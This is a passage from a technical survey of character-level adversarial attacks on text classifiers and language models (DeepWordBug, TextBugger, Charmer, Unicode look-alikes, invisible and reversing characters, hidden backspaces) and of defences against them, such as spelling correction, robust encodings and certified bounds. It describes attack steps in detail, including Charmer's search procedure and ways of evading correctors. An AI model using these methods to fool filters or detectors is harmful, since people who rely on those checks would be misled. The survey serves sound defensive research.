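A better method also considers how likely each error is. Let x be the string in the text and w a word the writer may have meant. The corrector looks for the w with the highest probability given x, which by Bayes' rule is

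P(w | x) = P(x | w) × P(w) / P(x).

P(x) is the same for every candidate, so the corrector can ignore it and choose

ŵ = the word w that maximises P(x | w) × P(w).

P(w) is how common the word w is, and P(x | w) is how often people type x when they mean w. Researchers call this the noisy-channel model because it treats the misspelling as a correct word distorted on its way to the reader.

Jurafsky and Martin apply it to the string *acress*. They take P(w) from word counts in a collection of 404 million words and P(x | w) from counts of typing errors. For *actress*, P(x | w) is the number of times people typed *c* for *ct*, divided by the number of times *ct* occurs. The table combines the two ways of adding an *s* to *acres*.

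| Candidate | Error | P(x given w) | P(w) | Product × 10⁹ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| across | *e* for *o* | 0.0000093 | 0.000299 | 2.8 |
| actress | missing *t* | 0.000117 | 0.0000231 | 2.7 |
| acres | extra *s* | 0.0000663 | 0.0000318 | 2.1 |
| access | *r* for *c* | 0.000000209 | 0.0000916 | 0.019 |
| caress | *ac* for *ca* | 0.00000164 | 0.00000170 | 0.0028 |
| cress | extra *a* | 0.00000144 | 0.000000544 | 0.00078 |

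*Across* scores highest by a small margin, but the intended word in "stellar and versatile acress whose combination of sass and glamour" is *actress*. The corrector can fix this error by replacing P(w) with the probability of the word in its context. Both candidates are equally likely after *versatile*, but the probability that *whose* comes next is 0.0010 after *actress* and 0.000006 after *across*. Multiplying these probabilities by P(x | w) makes *actress* about 2,000 times as likely as *across*.

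The error probabilities come from human mistakes, whereas DeepWordBug inserts and substitutes letters at random. This matters little if only one word is close to the misspelling, because the corrector will select it however unusual the error is. If several words are close, the corrector may select the one that best fits a human mistake instead of the original word.

### DeepWordBug with an autocorrector in place

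Gao and colleagues ran news stories through a freely available autocorrector, a program that replaces misspellings automatically, before giving them to a word-level LSTM. DeepWordBug had already made up to 30 edits to each story. The LSTM's accuracy on unedited stories was 88.45%.

| Edit to each chosen word | Accuracy without correction | Accuracy with correction | Share of the loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
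| Insert one letter | 12.28% | 82.07% | 92% |
| Swap two neighbouring letters | 14.77% | 77.34% | 85% |
| Substitute one letter | 12.28% | 74.85% | 82% |
| Delete one letter | 14.06% | 62.43% | 65% |
| Substitute two letters | 11.90% | 54.54% | 56% |
| Delete two letters | 14.25% | 33.67% | 26% |

The type of edit made almost no difference before correction, but it matters a great deal afterwards. A likely reason is that an insertion keeps all the original letters and makes the string longer, and few words are close to a long string. A deletion removes information and makes the string shorter, so more words are close enough to replace it. For example, deleting two letters from *foolish* can leave *foish*, which is two edits from *foolish* but only one from *fish*, so Norvig's method would choose *fish*.

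Accuracy of 34% is not far above the 25% that guessing among four topics would give. An attacker can therefore defeat this corrector by deleting one more letter from each chosen word, although this also makes the text harder to read. Gao and colleagues did not measure how well people understood the text when each chosen word was missing two letters.

DeepWordBug also made these edits without taking the corrector into account. An adaptive attack could test each misspelling against the corrector and keep only those it gets wrong.

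Gao and colleagues object to autocorrection for two reasons. They say it is slow because the autocorrector they used could not process texts in batches, which is a limitation of that program rather than of spelling correction in general. They also argue that an attacker could hide malicious content in deliberate misspellings, and that after the corrector cleaned these up, the model could not distinguish the message from a normal one.

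If correction restores the intended words, the model can judge the message on its actual content. But correction also removes the misspellings, which can themselves be a sign of spam, as in the Enron emails. A filter could keep this evidence by recording the number of flagged words alongside the corrected text.

### TextBugger after correction

Li and colleagues used a stronger corrector, a Microsoft service that uses context. The table shows TextBugger's success rates against five of the sentiment products before and after correction.

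| Product | IMDB, before | IMDB, after | Short reviews, before | Short reviews, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google Cloud NLP | 70.1% | 22.2% | 86.9% | 38.2% |
| IBM Watson | 97.1% | 27.1% | 98.8% | 36.3% |
| Microsoft Azure | 100.0% | 32.2% | 96.8% | 30.8% |
| Amazon AWS | 100.0% | 20.8% | 95.7% | 31.1% |
| Facebook fastText | 85.4% | 21.1% | 65.5% | 28.6% |

Correction also reduced DeepWordBug's success rates, to 10–16% on IMDB and 10–27% on the short reviews. It cut both attacks' successes by more than half against every product, but did not stop either attack completely.

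TextBugger's advantage comes partly from replacing whole words. The service undid fewer than 10% of these replacements, because they are correctly spelt words, as both *silly* and *foolish* are. Li and colleagues suggest that attackers could replace more words. This would help against a spelling checker, but it would no longer be a character-level attack. Since TextBugger rarely replaced words, some of its character edits must also have survived correction.

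On IMDB reviews, the service was best at undoing inserted spaces, but these are harder for a corrector that handles each string separately. It may change *f oolish* to *f foolish*, which leaves a stray letter but restores the important word. *Aw ful* is harder to fix, because *aw* is a word and *ful* is closer to *full* than to *awful*. To repair it, the program has to try joining neighbouring strings.

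### Why people's own errors are harder to correct

Belinkov and Bisk tested spelling correction on natural errors. They gave Google Translate the TED sentences into which they had inserted recorded misspellings, then corrected the sentences with Google's spelling checker and translated them again. For every error the checker detected, they accepted its first suggestion. The scores are BLEU:

| Language | Clean text | Natural errors | After correction | Share of the loss recovered |
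|---|---|---|---|---|
| French | 43.3 | 16.7 | 21.4 | 18% |
| German | 38.7 | 18.6 | 25.0 | 32% |
| Czech | 26.5 | 12.3 | 11.2 | none |

The recovery is much smaller than for DeepWordBug's one-letter edits. The comparison is rough because the tasks, measures and checkers all differ, but there is reason to expect natural errors to be harder for a checker. Attacks such as DeepWordBug almost always produce unknown strings, while people often write the wrong word and spell it correctly.

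Studies cited by Jurafsky and Martin suggest that between 25% and 40% of spelling errors are valid words. Their examples include "fifteen minuets" and "Can they lave him my messages?" Some are typing slips, which often turn one short word into another, and others come from confusing words that sound alike, such as *piece* and *peace*. By comparison, about 0.5% of random edits to *foolish* produced a valid word.

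A spelling checker misses grammatical errors for the same reason. If a French writer uses *veux* where the sentence needs *veut*, a word list can't detect the error because both are valid words. Many of the accent, sound-alike and verb-ending errors in Belinkov and Bisk's French collection are probably valid words too.

In Czech, the checker often detected the error but offered a long list of possible forms. Czech words take many endings, so a misspelt ending may be one letter away from several valid ones, and only the grammar of the sentence shows which is right. The first suggestion is often the wrong form. Using it may be worse than leaving the misspelling alone, because a wrong but valid word gives the translation system no sign of an error.

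A corrector can look for errors of this kind by treating every word as a possible mistake. Jurafsky and Martin give the example "two of thew". They assume that people type 95% of words correctly, so the score for keeping *thew* is 0.95 times its probability after "two of", or about 9.5 × 10⁻⁸. The score for *the* is about 333 × 10⁻⁸. The corrector replaces *thew* with *the* because, although people rarely mistype *the* as *thew*, *the* is much more common after "two of".

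The result depends on the assumed error rate. If the other figures stay the same and people mistype fewer than about one word in 670, the corrector keeps *thew*. A program that assumes too many errors will replace names and other rare words that the writer intended. To avoid this, modern correctors change a word only if the alternative is more probable by a set margin. Google's system also never changes numbers, punctuation or single-letter words. These precautions reduce false alarms, but attackers can exploit them.

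### Spaces, punctuation and unusual characters

The spelling checker's remaining gaps involve symbols rather than the choice of letters. Most of these edits use Unicode, the standard that gives each character in the world's writing systems its own number. Unicode normalisation can help by replacing variant forms of a character with a standard one, and its broader version also converts decorative letters to plain ones. A program can also use a table of confusable characters, which look alike, to replace a Cyrillic *а* with a Latin *a*.

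| Edit | Does a dictionary flag it? | Can a program repair it? | What normalisation or a table adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Space, *aw ful* | Usually, but not *a gain* for *again* | Yes, if it tries joining strings | Nothing |
| Apostrophe or hyphen, *withou't* | Usually, but not *with-out* if it checks each part separately | Yes, by deleting the mark | Nothing |
| Digit for a letter, *fo0lish* | Yes, unless it skips strings with digits | Yes, by ordinary correction | A table can map 0 to *o*, but must leave real numbers alone |
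| Full-width or mathematical letter | Yes | Yes | Normalisation restores the plain letter |
| Letter from another script, as in *nаture* with a Cyrillic *а* | Yes | Yes, if few letters changed | Normalisation does nothing; a table restores the letter |
| Invisible character inside a word | Only if it doesn't ignore such characters | Yes, by deleting the character | Normalisation usually leaves it; a list of invisible characters is needed |
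| Letters stored backwards but displayed forwards | Usually, since it reads *erutan* for *nature* | Not by ordinary correction | Neither helps; the program must follow the display order |
| Words hidden by backspaces | Not if the hidden words are spelt correctly | Yes, by applying the backspaces | Neither helps |

Even a short word can split into two real ones, as when *again* becomes *a gain*. The checker then finds nothing to flag, and only the context shows that something is wrong.

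Punctuation is difficult for spelling checkers because some marks belong inside words. In *Using Punctuation as an Adversarial Attack on Deep Learning Based NLP Systems*, Formento, Foo and colleagues (2023) modified DeepWordBug to insert only apostrophes and hyphens. In one film review, changing *without* to *withou't* switched the model's label from negative to positive. The attack lowered BERT's accuracy on short film reviews from 83.8% to 17.4% while changing 18% of the words.

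Words stay fairly readable even with many inserted apostrophes. Two people read lists of such words aloud at 63 words a minute, compared with 87 for unedited words and 7 for words with inserted letters. Two readers are too few for a precise estimate, but the difference between inserting apostrophes and inserting letters is large.

Formento and colleagues tried several ways of removing the marks. Deleting all punctuation stopped the attack but lowered accuracy on unedited reviews by 2.6 points, or by 0.6 points when they also trained the model on text without punctuation. Deleting only the marks inside words lowered accuracy by 1.2 points, and an attacker could evade it by adding a space beside the mark. Making an exception for apostrophes and hyphens did not lower accuracy, but it left the model vulnerable to those two marks. A narrower rule would delete a mark inside a word only if the string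 is unknown with the mark and known without it. This would repair *withou't* and leave *don't* alone, though an added space would defeat this rule too.

They also tested a grammar checker that rejected texts with too many errors. The abstract states that grammar checking does not mitigate punctuation attacks, but on film reviews the checker raised accuracy under attack from 19.6% to 65.6% for apostrophes and from 33.4% to 66.8% for hyphens. The attacks still removed 17 or 18 points with the checker in place, and its effect varied widely between datasets and models.

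### Look-alike letters

Replacing a letter with a look-alike can produce a word that looks normal to a reader but isn't in the dictionary. *nаture* with a Cyrillic *а* is one substitution away from *nature*, so an ordinary corrector can often repair it. If the attacker replaces four of the six letters, the edit distance is 4 and most correctors will fail to find the original. A corrector that uses a table of confusable characters can restore all four letters as easily as one.

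*Ontological Instability and Statistical Amplification* (2026) tested look-alike characters on a RoBERTa-based detector of machine-written text. The detector caught every unedited text. It missed 13% of texts when 5% of the characters were replaced, about 15 per text, and 41% when 20% were replaced. Replacing more characters had no further effect. The study attributes the missed texts to common tokens turning into rare or unknown ones. Rare tokens are the more likely cause, because RoBERTa's tokeniser builds its tokens from bytes and can represent any character without an unknown-word symbol.

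An English dictionary would flag the words that fooled this detector, and a table of look-alike characters would restore them. *Occluded Oculus* (2026), which uses such characters to disguise an author's writing style, concedes that specialised preprocessing could easily make them harmless. It also notes that unusual characters can help identify an author, so removing them may discard useful evidence. A program can avoid this loss by cleaning a copy of the text and keeping the original.

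*What You See Is Not Always What You Get* (Wen, Zhu and Chen, 2024) describes two Unicode Consortium tables of lookalike characters. The shorter one lists characters that fonts are meant to draw identically. The longer one adds characters that people commonly confuse, although how similar these look depends on the font. The longer table catches more edits but also changes more legitimate text.

In multilingual text, replacing every Cyrillic *а* with a Latin *a* would damage real Russian words, so a program can instead look for words that mix scripts. This test fails if every letter in a word has a look-alike. An attacker can write *pace* entirely in Cyrillic letters, and then only the surrounding English shows that the word is out of place.

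Added Arabic vowel marks are easier to remove. If the original tweets had none, deleting every mark would undo the attack that reduced AraBERT's accuracy to 2%.

### Edits that don't appear on the screen

In *Bad Characters*, Boucher, Shumailov and colleagues (2021) studied look-alike characters and three kinds of edit that use invisible or control characters. Three edits in a text were enough to break most of the models they tested. The attacks also worked on commercial systems from Microsoft and Google.

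The simplest of these edits puts an invisible character inside a word such as *nature*. A spelling checker that ignores such characters finds *nature* in its dictionary and reports no error, but the model still receives the altered word. The defender therefore has to delete the character from the model's input as well as the checker's. Deleting all invisible characters is safe for most English text, but Persian uses one of them to control how letters join, and some emoji use another to link several symbols.

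Control characters can also reverse the display order of text, a feature meant for languages written from right to left. The attacker stores *erutan* and adds control characters that display it backwards, so the reader sees *nature*. Deleting these characters leaves the word reversed on screen too. A program must first work out the displayed order, or convert the text to an image and read it back with character recognition.

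Backspaces can hide whole words. In an example from Wen and colleagues, the text contains "I do not authorise this", but backspaces inserted after *do not* erase those words on screen, so the reader sees "I authorise this". A dictionary check finds no misspelt words, yet the model receives the opposite of what the reader sees. Searching for the backspaces would expose the edit, since ordinary text should not contain them.

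*Fact-Saboteurs* (2022) used such edits to hide evidence from systems that check claims against documents. Its search ran the edited text through a BERT classifier and kept the changes that most reduced the probability of the correct answer. These changes were often to names and main verbs, the words that connect a document to a claim. Placing edits where they do the most damage doesn't hide them from a check for unexpected characters, which works the same anywhere in the text. Boucher and colleagues argue that language-processing systems should clean their input as other software does, and they provide an online tool that checks a string for these edits.

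Cleaning should come before spelling correction. Otherwise the corrector may replace *erutan* with an unrelated word, and the original can't be recovered from the corrected text.

It is less clear whether a large language model can do this checking itself. Wen and colleagues gave three OpenAI models short programs with correct descriptions and asked whether the two matched. The researchers altered between 20% and 100% of the eligible characters in the prompts, using look-alikes, invisible characters, reversals or backspaces. The two versions of GPT-3.5 got worse as the number of edits grew. GPT-4o answered "no" to almost all of the 6,000 altered prompts, even when only 20% of the eligible characters were altered.

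Wen and colleagues suggest that GPT-4o detected the strange characters and refused to approve the code, which would be useful in a security check. But the correct answer was always "yes", so a model that recognised the edits would have produced the same result as one that couldn't read the code.

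## Can a purpose-built corrector withstand an attacker who knows about it?

An adaptive attack, unlike DeepWordBug, tests its edits with the corrector in place. Pruthi and colleagues designed a corrector for this harder case. It runs before the classifier as a separate program, so it can serve several classifiers.

### A recogniser that ignores the order of the middle letters

The corrector builds on an earlier design, the semi-character recogniser, which describes each word by its first letter, its last letter and a count of each letter in between. *Nature* becomes *n*, *e* and one each of *a*, *t*, *u* and *r*. *Natrue* and *nrutae* have the same description, so rearranging the middle letters cannot affect the recogniser. The typo *natuee* changes the description slightly, because an *e* replaces the *r* in the count.

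A network reads these descriptions in both directions along the sentence, so it can use the words on either side to predict the intended word at each position. Pruthi and colleagues trained it on film reviews after misspelling the words by swapping, dropping, adding or mistyping letters.

The recogniser knows only the 10,000 most common words in those reviews. For anything else it predicts "unknown", and Pruthi and colleagues tried three ways of handling that:

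- **Pass-through** leaves the string as it is.
- **Neutral word** replaces it with *a*, which is about as common in favourable reviews as in unfavourable ones.
- **Background model** hands it to a second recogniser, which knows about 78,000 words from a larger collection of reviews.

They then attacked BERT with each defence in place. The attacker could edit only the inner letters of words with at least four letters, and tried every permitted edit until one changed the label. To make a second edit, the attacker kept the most damaging first edit and searched again. The word error rate is the share of words that a corrector gets wrong when every eligible word has a random misspelling.

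| Defence | Word error rate | Accuracy, no attack | One chosen edit | Two chosen edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 90.3% | 45.8% | 24.6% |
| Training on random misspellings | | 90.2% | 41.0% | 15.8% |
| Adversarial training | | 89.6% | 47.0% | 20.2% |
| Off-the-shelf corrector | 11.2% | 89.0% | 67.0% | 55.0% |
| Recogniser, pass-through | 10.2% | 89.8% | 68.0% | 58.5% |
| Recogniser, background model | 6.9% | 89.3% | 73.0% | 67.5% |
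| Recogniser, neutral word | 10.6% | 88.3% | 75.0% | 68.0% |

The best recogniser recovers about two thirds of the accuracy lost to one edit, but lowers accuracy on unedited reviews by two points. Its protection depends heavily on the type of edit. The design guarantees that swaps have no effect, so accuracy stays at 88.3%, but one added letter still lowers it to 78.0%.

Adversarial training barely helped. Pruthi and colleagues repeatedly attacked the current model and added some of the successful edits to its training data. The model learned those examples well but failed on words it had not seen under attack. Learning is easier for a recogniser because its training data includes the correct spelling of every misspelt word, while a classifier gets only one label for the whole review.

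The edits rarely affected human readers. In a small check, readers correctly identified the sentiment of 48 of 50 edited reviews that had fooled a classifier, and of 49 of 50 unedited reviews.

### Why reading letters made models more vulnerable

A model that reads letters or fragments can still use the undamaged part of a misspelt word, so one might expect it to resist misspellings better than a model that reads whole words. Under chosen edits, as mentioned earlier, the opposite happened:

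| Input to the classifier | No attack | One edit | Two edits | One edit, with recogniser (neutral word) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole words | 79.2% | 58.6% | 40.2% | 63.2% |
| Words and characters | 80.5% | 56.6% | 35.6% | 61.5% |
| Characters | 70.3% | 32.6% | 14.0% | 55.2% |
| Subwords (BERT) | 90.3% | 45.8% | 24.6% | 75.0% |

A single edit lowered the word-level model's score by 21 points, the character-level model's by 38 and BERT's by 45. The three models other than BERT share a design, so they can be compared fairly with each other, but BERT differs from them in much more than its input.

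An attacker gets fewer useful tries against a word-level model, because most misspellings become the same unknown-word symbol. If that symbol doesn't change the label, other misspellings of the same word rarely will either. For the other models, each misspelling is a new input. The byte-level model that coped comparatively well with ordinary English misspellings was not tested against an attacker searching for misspellings that change the label.

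The off-the-shelf corrector even made some models worse. Adding it lowered accuracy after one edit from 58.6% to 55.8% for the word-level model, and from 56.6% to 48.5% for the model that reads both words and characters. The corrector probably turned a harmless unknown word into one of several real words, some of which pointed to the wrong label.

### Sensitivity

The same reasoning explains the other odd result in the first table. The background model has the lowest word error rate, yet BERT is safer with the neutral word, whose error rate is 50% higher.

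Pruthi and colleagues call the missing factor sensitivity. Take a sentence s and n edited versions of it, s′₁ to s′ₙ. Let W be the recogniser and V the step that turns its output into the classifier's input. Then

sensitivity = average over s of [ number of distinct values among V(W(s′₁)), …, V(W(s′ₙ)) ] / n.

Suppose a review contains the word *dreary* and the attacker can drop any one of its four inner letters. The outputs below are invented.

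| Misspelling | Pass-through | Neutral word | Background model |
|---|---|---|---|
| deary | deary | a | dearly |
| drary | drary | a | dreary |
| drery | dreary | dreary | dreary |
| dreay | dreay | a | dreamy |
| Correct | 1 of 4 | 1 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| Sensitivity for BERT | 4/4 = 1.00 | 2/4 = 0.50 | 3/4 = 0.75 |

The background model restores the most words, but one of its mistakes is *dreamy*, which could make the review look favourable. With the neutral word, the attacker can never get a more useful replacement than *a*. Pass-through would also score only 0.50 for a word-level classifier, since *deary*, *drary* and *dreay* would all become the unknown-word symbol.

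The measured values follow this pattern. With the word-piece input that BERT uses, sensitivity was 30.3% for pass-through, 14.7% for the background model and 11.3% for the neutral word, and accuracy under attack rose as sensitivity fell. With a word-level classifier, pass-through and the neutral word both had a sensitivity of 11.3% and an accuracy under attack of 63.2%.

Sensitivity is less useful for comparing types of edit. With the neutral word, it was 17.5% for swaps, which did no damage, and 0.8% for added letters, which did the most. This happens because sensitivity is divided by n, which varies with the type of edit. An eight-letter word allows five inner swaps, so a single output gives a sensitivity of 20%. The same word allows 182 insertions of a letter between two others, so a single output gives about 0.5%.

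The neutral word also reduced BERT's accuracy at judging whether two sentences mean the same, from 89.0% to 84.0% on unedited pairs, because the recogniser overwrote some correctly spelt names. Pass-through did not reduce accuracy on unedited pairs, and it kept accuracy at 81.5% after two edits, compared with 31.0% for undefended BERT.

### Giving similar spellings one code

A defence can give up on restoring the right word if the number of possible outputs matters more. *Robust Encodings* (Jones, Jia and colleagues, 2020) sorts 100,000 common words into clusters and replaces every word with the most frequent member of its cluster. The classifier receives only this encoded text, both in training and in use.

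Words that share a misspelling should have the same code. *Aut* is one edit from both *at* and *aunt*, so if those two have different codes, an attacker can write *aut* to make the system read one as the other. A string that isn't on the word list gets the code of the most frequent listed word it could be a permitted misspelling of, or a placeholder if there is no such word.

Merging every pair of words that share a misspelling goes too far, because the links form chains. *At* and *about* have no misspelling in common, but *abet* shares one with each, so all three would end up in one cluster. Jones and colleagues therefore balance two quantities. Stability is high when the misspellings of a word reach few different codes:

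Stab = −Σ ρ(w) × (number of codes that misspellings of w can reach),

where ρ(w) is the frequency of word w. Fidelity is high when the code still tells common words apart:

Fid = −Σ ρ(w) × ‖v(w) − μ(w)‖².

Here v(w) is a one-hot vector for the word and μ(w) is the average vector of its cluster, weighted by frequency. Merging two words that each make up half of a text gives a fidelity of −0.5. If one makes up 90% and the other 10%, the fidelity is −0.18, so merging a rare word with a common one reduces fidelity less than merging two equally common words. The program starts with every word in its own cluster and repeatedly makes the merger that most improves 0.3 × Fid + 0.7 × Stab, until no merger improves it.

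This allows a guarantee that a corrector can't give. The attacker may now make one edit inside every word, and even "the movie was miserable" has 431,842,320 permitted versions. But if the misspellings of its four words could map to only one, two, one and three codes, the classifier could receive only 1 × 2 × 1 × 3 = 6 different inputs. A program can test the classifier on all six. If the label is right each time, no permitted edits can change it, however much the attacker knows about the clusters. For 66% of short film reviews, every permitted version led to the same input.

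The table gives average accuracy on six language tasks. The search covered a small sample of the permitted edits, so true accuracy in the first three rows could be lower.

| System | No attack | Under a search for bad edits | Under every permitted edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 86.2% | 6.6% | |
| BERT trained on random misspellings | 83.1% | 12.2% | |
| BERT with Pruthi's recogniser | 78.2% | 35.3% | |
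| BERT with all linked words merged | 72.7% | 70.6% | 70.0% |
| BERT with balanced clusters | 76.1% | 73.4% | 71.3% |

This defence lowered accuracy on clean text by an average of ten points. The loss was about 4 points for spotting paraphrases and 15.5 for judging whether one sentence follows from another, probably because the second task depends more on exact wording. Ten points is a large loss for a service whose users mostly spell correctly, but the recogniser lost eight on average in this test and offered far less protection.

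Defending against attacks that only rearrange inner letters reduces accuracy less. Jones and colleagues built a separate set of clusters for these attacks, based on the first letter, the last letter and the sorted letters in between. Accuracy was 81.4% with or without the attack, which reduced ordinary BERT's accuracy to 15.7%.

### Charmer

Both defences assume that the attacker leaves the first and last letters of each word alone. Abad Rocamora and colleagues dropped that assumption in tests with their attack, Charmer. Charmer uses only the model's scores, and it searches for places in the text where an edit would matter rather than for important words.

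A text with L characters has 2L + 1 such places, namely the characters themselves and the gaps before, between and after them. *Dull* has nine. Charmer works in rounds:

1. It puts a space in each place in turn, replacing a character or filling a gap, and records the model's output. If the place already holds a space, it removes the space instead.
2. It keeps the 20 places where this did the most harm.
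3. In each of those places it tries every character in the alphabet, and also deletion.
4. It keeps the most harmful result. If the label has changed, the attack has succeeded. Otherwise the next round starts from the edited text.

Harm is the highest score of any wrong label minus the score of the right one, and the attack succeeds once this reaches zero. Each round adds at most one insertion, deletion or substitution, so limiting the number of rounds limits the edit distance. Charmer allows 10 rounds for most texts and 20 for news stories.

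For a review of 100 characters and an alphabet of 60 symbols, trying every one-character edit would take up to 201 × 61 = 12,261 runs of the model. The position test reduces this to 201 + 20 × 61 = 1,421. Charmer also repeats the test after each edit, which avoids DeepWordBug's weakness of relying on a ranking from the unedited text.

The shortcut weakens the attack very little. In a later experiment on small character-level classifiers, the same group compared Charmer with an exhaustive search of all single edits to news stories. Accuracy was 62.20% under Charmer and 62.07% under the exhaustive search.

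Charmer succeeded against BERT on every short film review, with an average of 1.47 edits, and on 98.5% of news stories, with an average of 3.68 edits. DeepWordBug succeeded on 81.4% of the reviews and 60.5% of the news stories. A faster version of Charmer, which keeps only one place per round, succeeded on 95.5% of the reviews against Llama 2-Chat, a language model with 7 billion parameters.

### Lifting one restriction at a time

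Abad Rocamora and colleagues then put Pruthi's recogniser or Jones's encodings in front of BERT and attacked short film reviews under five restrictions taken from the earlier work. They lifted these one by one while keeping the other four. The table gives Charmer's success rates:

| Restriction lifted | Recogniser | Robust encodings |
|---|---|---|
| None | 70.34% | 0.96% |
| Use only lowercase English letters | 99.22% | 98.09% |
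| Leave the first character alone | 98.58% | 88.93% |
| Leave the last character alone | 93.91% | 71.72% |
| Leave words of fewer than four characters alone | 74.61% | 0.96% |
| Edit each word only once | 74.09% | 5.46% |
| All five | 100.00% | 100.00% |

The jump from 0.96% to 98.09% comes from letting the attacker use characters other than lowercase letters, such as spaces, digits and punctuation. This result is for the robust encodings, which don't correct anything, although the paper's introduction attributes it to "typo-corrector defenses".

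In the first row, the encodings held up as guaranteed, and Charmer found almost no successful attacks within the permitted set. The recogniser, which had no guarantee, failed on 70% of reviews even though the attacker obeyed every rule. Pruthi and colleagues had reported much better results, partly because they stopped at two edits and limited wrong letters to neighbouring keys. For typos inside words, the encodings therefore provide reliable protection with a known trade-off, while the recogniser can stop a cautious attacker but only delay a persistent one.

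How much the other rows matter depends on whether the restrictions are reasonable. The restrictions are meant to keep every word readable, and misspellings at the start of a word do slow readers most. But an attacker only needs readers to understand the message as a whole. With no restrictions, Charmer beat the recogniser with an average of 1.28 edits per review, and most reviews stay clear after losing a word. In some reviews, though, a single edit can change the meaning, as when *not* becomes *now*, so success rates for unrestricted edits may include cases in which the right answer changed too.

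Some of these gaps look easier to close than others. A program that joins split words and removes stray symbols before the recogniser runs would undo many of the edits in the second row. It would not correct a wrong first letter, which alone brings the recogniser's failure rate to 98.58%. Jones's method could permit such edits and rebuild its clusters, but then more words would share misspellings and merge, and accuracy on clean text would presumably fall further.

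### Adversarial training with a stronger attack

Abad Rocamora and colleagues conclude that adversarial training is more promising than correction, which seems to contradict Pruthi's results. The results probably differ because the two groups trained their models differently. Pruthi and colleagues added a random selection of the edits that had fooled the model, while Abad Rocamora and colleagues used Charmer to search for the worst edit throughout training.

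With one unrestricted character edit per review, Charmer changed the label of 64.0% of the reviews that ordinary BERT had classified correctly. After BERT was trained with Charmer, new attacks on the retrained model succeeded 20.3% of the time, but accuracy on unedited reviews fell from 92.4% to 87.2%. Training against an attack that replaces whole words did not protect BERT from character edits, whose success rate rose slightly from 64.0% to 67.3%.

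These rates are for attacks limited to one edit, while the tests of the recogniser and the encodings allowed up to ten, so comparing the results doesn't tell us which defence is stronger. The rates are still evidence that training can give some protection against edits anywhere in a word, including its first letter.

Charmer is slow to use in training. Abad Rocamora, Schlarmann and colleagues (2025), in *Robustness in Both Domains*, replaced it with a faster attack that tests 50 random positions, then 50 random characters at the most damaging one. This cut the time to attack a batch of 128 sentences from 118 seconds to 3, with almost no loss of protection. They used the attack to train the text half of CLIP, a model that matches images with captions. When the model sorted news stories by topic, this training raised its accuracy after one edit chosen by an attacker from 44.5% to 63.3%. Training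 on random edits achieved about half of that gain, considerably more than random edits achieved in Ebrahimi's work with HotFlip.

### Newer correctors

Recent papers still treat spelling correction as a usable defence against character-level attacks. *S-GBT* (Bouri, Erradi and Saoud, 2026), which presents a defence against word replacement, focuses on words partly because spelling correction can sometimes handle character edits. Direct tests of correction are less encouraging, even when the edits are random.

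Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning*, misspelled a tenth of the words in two sets of questions for large language models and tried several repairs. The sets were yes-or-no questions about a passage and school maths problems. With a model of 8 billion parameters and 100 questions per test, a spelling checker changed the number of correct answers by +3 and −1 on the passages, and by +2 and −4 on the maths. Changes this small could easily be due to chance.

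Asking the model to repair the text itself was worse. It recovered half the loss on maths problems with wrong-key typos, but accuracy on the passages fell from 73% to 13% because the model rewrote material the question depended on. A 70-billion-parameter model fully repaired the passages with wrong-key typos but made no difference in the other three tests.

Zhu and colleagues also built a detector that looks for words that split into rare or surprising fragments. It found misspelt words fairly well, with an F1 score of 0.77 to 0.81. The repair step restored the right word only 67–70% of the time, had a false-repair rate of 22–25%, and did not significantly improve accuracy in any of eight tests. A wrong but fluent word did more harm than the misspelt one, as the Czech endings did in Belinkov and Bisk's experiment. Substituting a neutral word, as Pruthi does, avoids this problem because it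 involves no guess at the original, but it would be a poor choice for a maths problem, where almost every word matters.

Part of this failure comes from swaps that changed numbers. On the maths problems, these swaps turned a right answer into a wrong one 77% of the time, compared with 33% for other swaps. If 14 becomes 41, neither a corrector nor a person can detect the change. Such an edit changes the question, so it falls outside the usual definition of a character-level attack.

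Korean poses a different difficulty because its syllables are written as blocks of smaller letters, and mistyping one letter can produce a different valid block. Lee and Lee (2026) report in *Quantifying and Mitigating Korean Jamo-Level Typographical Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* that existing correction systems don't reliably repair these errors.

### Guarantees for edits anywhere in the text

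Jones's guarantee covers a fixed list of edits inside words, so people can still argue about which restrictions on the attacker are fair. *Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance* (Abad Rocamora, Chrysos and Cevher, 2025) removes that argument with a guarantee that covers any insertion, deletion or substitution. The method limits how far a single edit can move the classifier's scores.

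Let g(S) be the score of the predicted label minus the score of a rival label for text S. If a number G exists such that

|g(S) − g(S′)| ≤ G × (edit distance between S and S′)

for every other text S′, then no attack with fewer than g(S)/G edits can make the rival win. With g = 2.6 and G = 1, two edits anywhere in the text are harmless. The method finds a limit for each layer of the network, multiplies them to get G, and trains the network so that G stays at or below 1. Checking a text then takes one run of the model.

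The table gives the share of texts that the classifier labels correctly, without an attack, under Charmer, and with a guarantee:

| Texts | No attack | One edit by Charmer | Guaranteed for one edit | Guaranteed for two edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG's News | 74.8% | 62.2% | 38.8% | 13.9% |
| Short film reviews | 69.7% | 45.3% | 18.7% | 1.8% |
| IMDB | 74.6% | 67.4% | 31.4% | 5.9% |
| Fake news (50 articles) | 98.0% | 92.0% | 91.3% | 75.3% |

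Except on fake news, far more texts survive attack than the guarantee covers, because multiplying the layer limits together overstates how much an edit can change the output. The classifiers are also weak to begin with. They have a single layer of filters over characters, and their 74.8% accuracy on AG's News is well below the roughly 90% that Gao and colleagues' LSTM reached. The method doesn't extend to BERT or current language models because it cannot bound the effect of a tokeniser and the transformer design has no fixed limit G. *Lipschitz Thinking* (October 2026), a tutorial on this family of methods, still described the work as a first step into language.

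Another kind of guarantee does work with large models, but it is probabilistic. The system makes many copies of a text, deletes each token in each copy with probability p, classifies the copies and takes a vote. If an attacker replaces r tokens, a copy loses all of them with probability p^r, and the remaining text is the same as if there had been no attack. The attack can therefore change a label's share of the vote by at most 1 − p^r. If p is 0.9 and the right label wins 95% of the votes in a two-label task, that label keeps its majority after five replacements, since 0.95 − (1 − 0.9⁵) ≈ 0.54. *CERT-ED* (2024) proves that replacement is the worst case, so the same limit holds for insertions and deletions.

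Deleting nine in ten tokens leaves very little of a short text, but long texts tolerate more deletion. *AdaptDel* (Huang, Ohrimenko and colleagues, 2025) therefore varies the deletion rate with the length of the text. On four language tasks, this greatly enlarged the set of altered texts that the guarantee covers and kept accuracy on clean text nearly unchanged.

These guarantees are measured in tokens, though, and one wrong letter can change several tokens. When *natuee* splits into *nat*, *ue* and *e*, a single typo uses three of the five permitted edits.

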